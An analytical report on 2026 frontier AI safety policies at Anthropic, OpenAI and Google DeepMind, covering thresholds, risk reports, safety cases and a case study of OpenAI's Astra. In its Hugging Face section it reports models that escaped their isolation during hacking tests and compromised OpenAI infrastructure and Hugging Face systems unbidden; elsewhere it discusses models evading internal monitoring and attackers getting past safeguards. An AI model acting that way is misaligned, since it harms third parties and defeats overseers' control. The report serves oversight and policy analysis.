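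Models soon became too capable for tests of this kind. LessWrong user wunan quoted a complaint that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, and that the company offered very little other evidence against an imminent acceleration. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, and it rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before.

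Its policy of July 2026 therefore also looks at how fast the company's models are improving. Anthropic considers the threshold met if either of two things happens:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
- It observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and it is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

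To judge whether the pace of progress has doubled, the company compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Faster progress because of more staff or more chips would not be enough.

The policy defines "double the rate" as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so double the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold.

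If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold gain. That equals three years of normal progress in algorithms, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Research on algorithms must therefore go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

Researchers' work must speed up more than algorithmic progress does, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter about equally. In that model, a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms requires a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She calls this very uncertain, though it is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that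 Anthropic staff informally report.

People's reports of how much AI speeds up their work are weak evidence on their own. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial used older tools, and the effect on speed may be very different today, but the developers were poor judges of their own speed.

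### METR's estimate

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

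METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an internal index that combines many test scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The answer also depended on choices in the analysis. Reasonable alternatives gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, which would make its recent speed-up look larger than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

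METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, although factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its main conclusions freely and could say that redactions had occurred. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster research could spread the danger the threshold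 addresses. But the company under review therefore decides how much of the evidence the public sees.

### The August report

METR also objected to how Anthropic had described its own research speed-up in August. The public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

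METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right. Reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so an estimate 0.03 below two can't show whether the company has crossed the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

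Under the rule that Anthropic applied to Opus 4, a plausible crossing would probably have been enough for the company to act. Under the 2026 wording, the company considers the threshold met if it determines that progress has doubled or that it expects progress to double, so doubt alone no longer seems to be enough.

### A verdict based on expected progress

Anthropic gave its verdict in the documents it filed with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. In the original filing, on 26 October 2026, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

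On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

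Counting expected progress makes sense because test scores lag behind the research that produced them, but a forecast is even harder to check than a score. As Zinner points out, Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR had to leave out the company's forecasts because of the redactions.

The verdict did not require Anthropic to pause training or withhold a model. Under its policy, the company plans to do the following once it meets the threshold:

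- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings
- make its own staff better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes together
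- publish its progress and findings in risk reports, with review by at least one independent outside party

In the filing, Anthropic said that it was still "evaluating the implications".

The May 2025 policy was stricter on one point, because for a dramatic acceleration it required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which would protect a model's weights against theft by states. The 2026 policy includes protection of roughly that strength in its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" by itself. When the company declared that it had crossed this threshold, one of its most serious, crossing it therefore required less of the company than it would have a year earlier.

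### Whether the reports support their conclusions

A company's verdict on a model is only as sound as its reasoning from the test results. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines that reasoning at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It mainly criticizes the companies for publishing high scores and then saying their models were safe without explaining why the scores implied this. For example, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities related to weapons, but the results it shared came from six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison, and readers could not tell what result would have changed its conclusion.

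In March 2026, METR found that Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented the evidence clearly (METR, 2026). Two months later, it was much more critical of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. It overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely, which is close to what METR reported at Anthropic in November.

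METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because by then neither its own tests nor several months of public use had shown any sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had therefore released the model before the better evidence for its conclusion was available.

The same difficulty arose with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model whose abilities jumped well ahead of the earlier trend. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that this was its most direct evidence but also the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly". Another piece of evidence was a staff survey about productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made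 Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for basic details of the survey, including what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

Companies also set the terms on which reviewers work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, using only the company's internal version of it. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. But readers who see only published reviews cannot tell whether a company has ever blocked one, unless the reviewer keeps the right to say so.

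## What company policies require once a threshold is crossed

When a company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, its frontier safety framework sets out what staff must do before they train the model further, use it internally or release it. OpenAI sets specific duties for each threshold. Anthropic did the same until February 2026, when it replaced most of those duties with regular public reports on risk. Google DeepMind makes release depend on a safety case.

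| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | High: strong security. Critical: sufficient safeguards, and a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | No automatic stop, except in some situations that depend on competitors | A response plan that a company council approves |
| Internal use | High in cybersecurity: safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use. Critical: sufficient safeguards throughout | Published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | A safety case for large-scale use of models that reach its AI research thresholds |
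| Public release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | A safety case that a company council finds adequate |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company councils |

The Google DeepMind column describes its 2025 rules. The company updated its framework in April 2026.

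### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

When a model reaches a High threshold, OpenAI requires strong security during development, to make the model harder to steal, and sufficient safeguards before release. The details vary by area. In biology and chemistry, the safeguards must stop malicious users. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect itself from the model before using it widely inside the company, because a model skilled at hacking might get past internal monitoring. In AI self-improvement, the only specific requirement at High is security.

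A model that reaches a Critical threshold, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach one, needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In all three areas, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written such a standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical threshold. It was still revising the framework when it classed Astra as Critical in September 2026.

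OpenAI must halt development even if it wants to continue, but it writes the standard for ending the halt. The framework sets no minimum for that standard and doesn't require outside approval. It also doesn't specify whether "further development" includes safety training and testing, which OpenAI would have to keep doing to learn whether its safeguards work.

OpenAI has since added rules for training that apply whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors all reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of this kind continues. At the time, OpenAI was still working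 on a framework to make this a formal rule.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides safeguards by stage. During research, the company contains models in isolated computing environments. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For public release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments organised into AI Safety Levels, which were modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model showed an ability assigned to a higher level, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy it unless that level's safeguards were in place.

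Until October 2024, each level in Anthropic's policy described both a type of model and a set of safeguards. After that, the levels described only safeguards, so Anthropic could strengthen its protection against one ability without putting the whole model in a new class.

Revisions to Anthropic's policy up to version 2.2, in May 2025, kept the if-then structure but made many of its terms less specific. Anthropic stopped naming in advance the tests for whether a model had crossed a threshold, because its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one and a fixed test might miss a new danger. Staff instead had to show that a model fell short of the threshold, a rule Anthropic later applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also replaced much of its list of required ASL-3 safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards had to achieve. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment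 to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below.

The early rules were specific enough for Anthropic to catch itself breaking them. According to the policy history published by Anthropic (2026), a review of the first year found four shortfalls:

- Staff finished one round of tests three days late.
- They replaced some of the tasks named in the policy without first changing the policy.
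- Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts.
- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

### Risk Reports and public goals

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, mainly because the old one bound the company regardless of what its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding standards are now recommendations for the industry. Under these recommendations, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a "strong argument" that the model will not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for several dangers but doesn't guarantee it.

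Anthropic still has some firm duties. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises protection at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards. It still uses the levels to describe safeguards it already has, but it no longer uses them to set requirements for future models because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid".

The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models, and any internal ones that it has found to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. For each threat, staff describe what the models can do, how they tend to behave, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. They then determine whether the models' benefits justify the risks and, if so, explain why.

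These reports don't come out with each new model, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For internal models, the deadline runs from when Anthropic determines that a model's risks significantly exceed those it has analysed before. If staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes that determination on 20 March, the analysis is due by 19 April, seven weeks after the model went into use. Someone must still approve the internal deployment.

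Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its security, alignment, safeguards and policy work. It calls them "public goals" rather than "hard commitments", and it grades its own progress. It says it will try not to weaken a goal just because the company can't reach it. By April 2026 it had met two goals: launching a set of ambitious security research projects, and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are easy to verify, but starting a project or finishing a report doesn't show that the risk has fallen. Anthropic then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the work itself.

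Anthropic's policy does not by itself require the company to stop if a Risk Report finds that the risk is high, except under the commitments that depend on competitors. In other cases, the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

### Google DeepMind and other developers

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 rules, staff draw up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, which serves as an early warning. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a list of bodies that might approve the plan, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Because the list uses "such as" and "and/or", outsiders can't know in advance which body will decide. In September 2025 the company extended its safety-case reviews, which had covered public launches, to large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research thresholds.

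Meta's February 2025 framework had two levels, similar to OpenAI's. If Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. It would withhold from release any model that gave attackers significant help. xAI's August 2025 framework instead set a numerical test for safeguards, requiring a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries before it could be deployed. Such a rule is easy to check, but a user who keeps rephrasing a forbidden request may still get an answer.

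METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that all 12 companies' policies it compares have provisions for accountability and policy updates. In an earlier edition covering only three companies, METR found that each had set conditions for halting development and deployment if its safeguards were inadequate.

### Evidence that the safeguards are good enough

OpenAI's staff first write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches safeguards to each one, and gives evidence of how well those safeguards work. It also covers the limits of that evidence and estimates the remaining risk.

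OpenAI can make three kinds of claim about malicious users: they cannot get dangerous help from the model, monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or only trustworthy people have access. To address the risk of a misaligned model, it can argue that the model can't act by itself, that it reliably behaves well or follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch it, or that it lacks the access it would need to cause harm. For each plausible route to severe harm that OpenAI knows of, at least one of these claims must adequately address it.

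Evidence for these claims comes partly from people who try to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring how often they succeed with a given amount of effort, how much harmful activity the monitors detect, how quickly staff fix a new workaround, and whether banned users can open new accounts. The company used to rerun its capability tests with safeguards switched on, but now calls that approach "flawed". A model trained to refuse will score badly on such a test, but the low score is weak evidence of what an attacker could do after getting past the refusals.

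A safety case puts this kind of evidence into a single argument. The writer starts with a main claim, such as that releasing a model will not make a biological attack significantly more likely. They break it into smaller claims about the model, its users and its safeguards, then support each with evidence. A reviewer can then see which evidence each conclusion depends on. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie the argument to a particular setting, so a safety case for a small group of trusted users would not justify a release to everyone.

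How the claims depend on each other matters as much as whether each one is true. In a hypothetical example, a company's filters stop 99 of every 100 attackers, and its monitors catch 90% of those who get past the filters. If the two safeguards fail independently, one attacker in 1,000 succeeds. But if the technique that gets past the filters also evades the monitors, the figure is close to one in 100. A company that tested each safeguard separately could underestimate the remaining risk nearly tenfold.

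Other industries have used safety cases for a long time, but it is unclear how well the method suits AI. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. They usually consider only harm from its intended use, in the conditions it was designed for. A general-purpose model has no short list of intended uses, and companies worry most about people who deliberately misuse it. The boundary is also hard to draw. If a customer connects a model to laboratory equipment, the developer has to decide whether the equipment is part of the system. The developer may miss a risk if it leaves the equipment out, but including it means making promises about something the developer doesn't control.

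OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI may not yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, and treats them as an aspiration. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and that they consider using them to check compliance with future laws.

Even with good evidence, someone has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework sets no maximum. Its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the reports, may also consider the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic weighs the remaining risk against the benefits, so it could accept a fairly large risk from a very useful model. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't refer to benefits, although its leaders may well consider them in practice.

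A company that cannot justify releasing a model to the public may be able to justify releasing it to a smaller group. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted these tools because they could help attackers as well as defenders. The company acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some businesses and agencies from doing legitimate work to fix their own security flaws. Restricting a release therefore also reduces safety in some ways, and the company needs a reliable way to decide whom to trust with access.

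### People who recommend, approve and object

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different terms. The chief executive or someone they name then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

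The advisory group has little power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also act without the group, which, in the framework's words, cannot "filibuster". The group might still influence a launch, because a chief executive who overruled it would have to expect some staff to find out. OpenAI documents its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations.

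The September 2026 guidelines would give more people the power to stop a training run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. After the training team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which includes an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff later discover a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a plan to pause all the affected training.

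Giving each reviewer a veto is a much stronger check than an advisory group that leadership can bypass. But the veto covers training runs, not releases, and OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The reviewers are also senior managers, who may be reluctant to stop a project that the chief executive wants.

Company policies also depend on the staff who gather the evidence. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers an August Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders for its three risk areas all reported to the head of safety.

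OpenAI's nonprofit parent also has authority over these decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, argues that safety and security are the one narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control. On that view, the nonprofit is accountable for decisions such as how soon to resume training after an incident.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, must then both approve the report, so either can presumably block it. The two also decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release.

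The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report only after this approval. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors. Both the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The Trust can demand an outside review of any report, and Anthropic needs its consent to the choice of reviewers. The Trust can use these powers to expose a bad decision, but it cannot veto an ordinary release.

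At least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted report. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, and they can take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

### Binding rules or judgment

With a binding rule, staff know what they will need and can start early. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards seven months before it used them for Claude Opus 4, and it counts this kind of pressure to prepare among the successes of its earlier policies. Binding rules also make a company easier to trust, because others can check whether it kept its word, while no one can check in the same way whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic could find that its tests were three days late only because its policy set a date.

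But a fixed rule can also hurt safety work. Anthropic's original three-month testing interval led teams to test often instead of improving their tests, so the company extended it to six months. Its first policy also required ASL-3 safeguards for models that could, to a specified degree, copy themselves and survive on their own. Anthropic later concluded that this level of ability did not call for such strict measures.

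Rules based on lists of dangerous abilities have another weakness. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that such lists will always be incomplete, because advanced AI may behave in ways nobody could have anticipated. A danger missing from the list wouldn't trigger any rule, although people free to use their judgment could still respond to it.

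The most serious objection to binding rules is that if crossing a threshold is very burdensome, the company has a reason to find that its model falls just short, or to change the rule first. Anthropic's history gives some grounds for this worry. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protecting models against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, to Opus 4. The company argued that attackers were more likely to trick a public model than to get help from one of the few employees able to steal it. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell how much the approaching launch influenced the change.

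In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research, although it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, similar to the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, and replaced the policy two weeks later.

Other cases fit the objection less well. OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though that level carries the harshest consequence in its framework. Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November 2026, after making the consequences lighter, but by then the evidence was also stronger. A handful of decisions at two companies is too few to show how much the consequences affect whether a company declares a threshold met.

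MIRI thinks developers should halt any approach whose estimated risk to society exceeds its expected benefits. Anthropic's risk-benefit determination sounds similar, but Anthropic makes it itself and has an incentive to favor release, because the company gains revenue and influence from it. Most of the people exposed to the risk have no say in the decision.

How firmly a rule binds a company also depends on how easily the company can change it. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. Its board must approve each change after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, changes to the framework go through the same process as a launch, so the leaders a rule is supposed to constrain can rewrite it unless the board steps in.

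A reasonable compromise is to make the immediate response automatic and leave later decisions to judgment, roughly as OpenAI does when monitoring its training runs. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because such a pause is short and only mildly disruptive, staff have little reason to avoid triggering it.

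Companies could treat capability thresholds in a similar way. If staff could not rule out that a model had crossed one, the company would automatically stop scaling it up for a few weeks and inform the board. People with no responsibility for the launch would then decide whether to resume. They could still be wrong, but the company would have to justify restarting the work, instead of critics having to justify stopping it.

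## A worked case: OpenAI's Astra in 2026

In September 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the top level in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard for safeguards and security. OpenAI paused some work and continued other work. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical.

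### The threshold

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI set in April 2025:

- It can find flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working zero-day exploits for them "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A hardened system has extra protection against attack.
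- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it "only a high level desired goal".

Neither condition includes a number, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" target must be. OpenAI fears that one person could use such a model to cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. A model could do some of this damage before release, which is a good reason for the rule to cover development.

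### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had already slowed its research because models other than Astra had got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of hacking ability. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test them fully, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

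OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer told a security conference in the first week of August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, so the slowdown had already begun by then.

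### From first warning to release

On 7 August OpenAI announced that, based on several days of internal tests and experts' opinions, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. It also extended its monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools.

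On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in training. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Many Astra workloads remained on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments, and staff moved safety and alignment work first. Monitoring alone increased the computing power needed to run the models it covered by about 20%.

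OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and, in the same post, that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Approved defenders would get access later through the Daybreak Blue programme.

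The pause in some of Astra's own training and the work on its safeguards delayed the version released in September. Holding back the large run did not by itself delay that version, because the run was for future versions. OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

### The evidence for a Critical rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. It got full marks even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be too high because Astra may have come across the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw the test supplied, then recalled a different known flaw and succeeded with that one.

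OpenAI therefore built a newer test set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The fall from 100% to 39% does not show how much leaked answers had helped, because the tests differ in other ways. The newer flaws may be harder, and the older test gives credit for partial progress, while OpenAI describes the newer results in terms of complete attacks. However, the newer test separates the two models more clearly. Sol scored 78.5% on the older test, which left Astra little room to do better, but on the newer test Astra's score was more than three times Sol's.

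OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the public version's protections, then another 12 hours to break into the public version. It defeated the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

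Irregular, an outside security firm, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges.

OpenAI could have argued from this evidence that Astra fell below the threshold. Irregular's results count against the claim that Astra can defeat hardened targets, and one browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems. OpenAI gave the model the stricter rating anyway. The company had better access to its own evidence than anyone outside, and its readiness to accept the more burdensome rating counts in its favour.

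### Which cause led to which decision

OpenAI has not explained the slowdown consistently. On 18 August it attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results. It told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that after the incident it had paused training for two weeks to harden its training infrastructure. The table uses the most specific explanation available for each decision.

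| Decision | Main cause | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Pause research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI restored limited code execution, then reviewed each kind of work |
| Pause some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks | Hugging Face incident | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Pause Astra activities that lacked the new security controls | Astra's test results | Many were still on hold on 18 August |
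| Monitor every use of Astra with tools | Astra's test results | OpenAI built a similar system for the public release |
| Hold back the largest planned training run | Both | The run restarted on 28 August |
| Delay the release and limit access to advanced cyber abilities | Astra's test results | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September |

The two-week pause in training is weak evidence that the framework's threshold constrained OpenAI. The pause looks most like the halt that the framework requires, and Fortune linked it to the company's commitment to pause at the Critical level. But if OpenAI's September explanation is right, a security failure caused the pause, and the company would probably have stopped training even if Astra had done badly on every hacking test. The decisions of 7 August are better evidence because they followed directly from the test results.

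### A partial halt

OpenAI never reported stopping all development of Astra. It continued the smaller runs, as well as training and tests that met the new security controls. Taken literally, the framework's instruction to "halt further development" covers both.

OpenAI could argue that Astra was only possibly Critical until 1 September. When a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, the framework requires the company to start working on safeguards, which OpenAI did. But on that reading, the duty to halt began on 1 September, the day OpenAI announced that the safeguards were sufficient, so the duty never stopped any work.

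Another possible defence is that the controls announced on 7 August were the beginning of a Critical standard, so work that complied with them could continue. This is a sensible way to manage risk, but it would let OpenAI end a halt on the day it started by publishing a list of controls and finding that the most important work already met them.

Under either defence, OpenAI still needed a standard by 28 August. The run that restarted that day was for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI presumably expected to be at least as good at hacking. The rule on safeguards during development also covers models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, even if they haven't reached it yet.

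The framework still seems to have had some influence. It described the danger and gave staff a reason to act before they were certain. OpenAI published its doubts the morning after reaching them and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

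But OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed security incidents of their own, and members of Congress were pushing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the article *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). OpenAI might have slowed down that month even without a framework.

### Who wrote the Critical standard

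OpenAI wrote the standard itself, in stages, while some of the work it covered was already under way. On 7 August it listed several security controls. On 18 August it gave examples of stricter requirements for isolating and monitoring models. Ten days later it restarted the large run, and it afterwards said that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then.

On 1 September, four days after the restart, OpenAI published the nearest thing to a general Critical standard, under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to attack hardened targets. OpenAI also requires both a very high standard of alignment and safeguards that quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

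These are goals without pass marks. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of a difficult set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol, but OpenAI did not state what figure would have been too low. The test also left out the filters and monitors that protect the public version, so the figure doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed.

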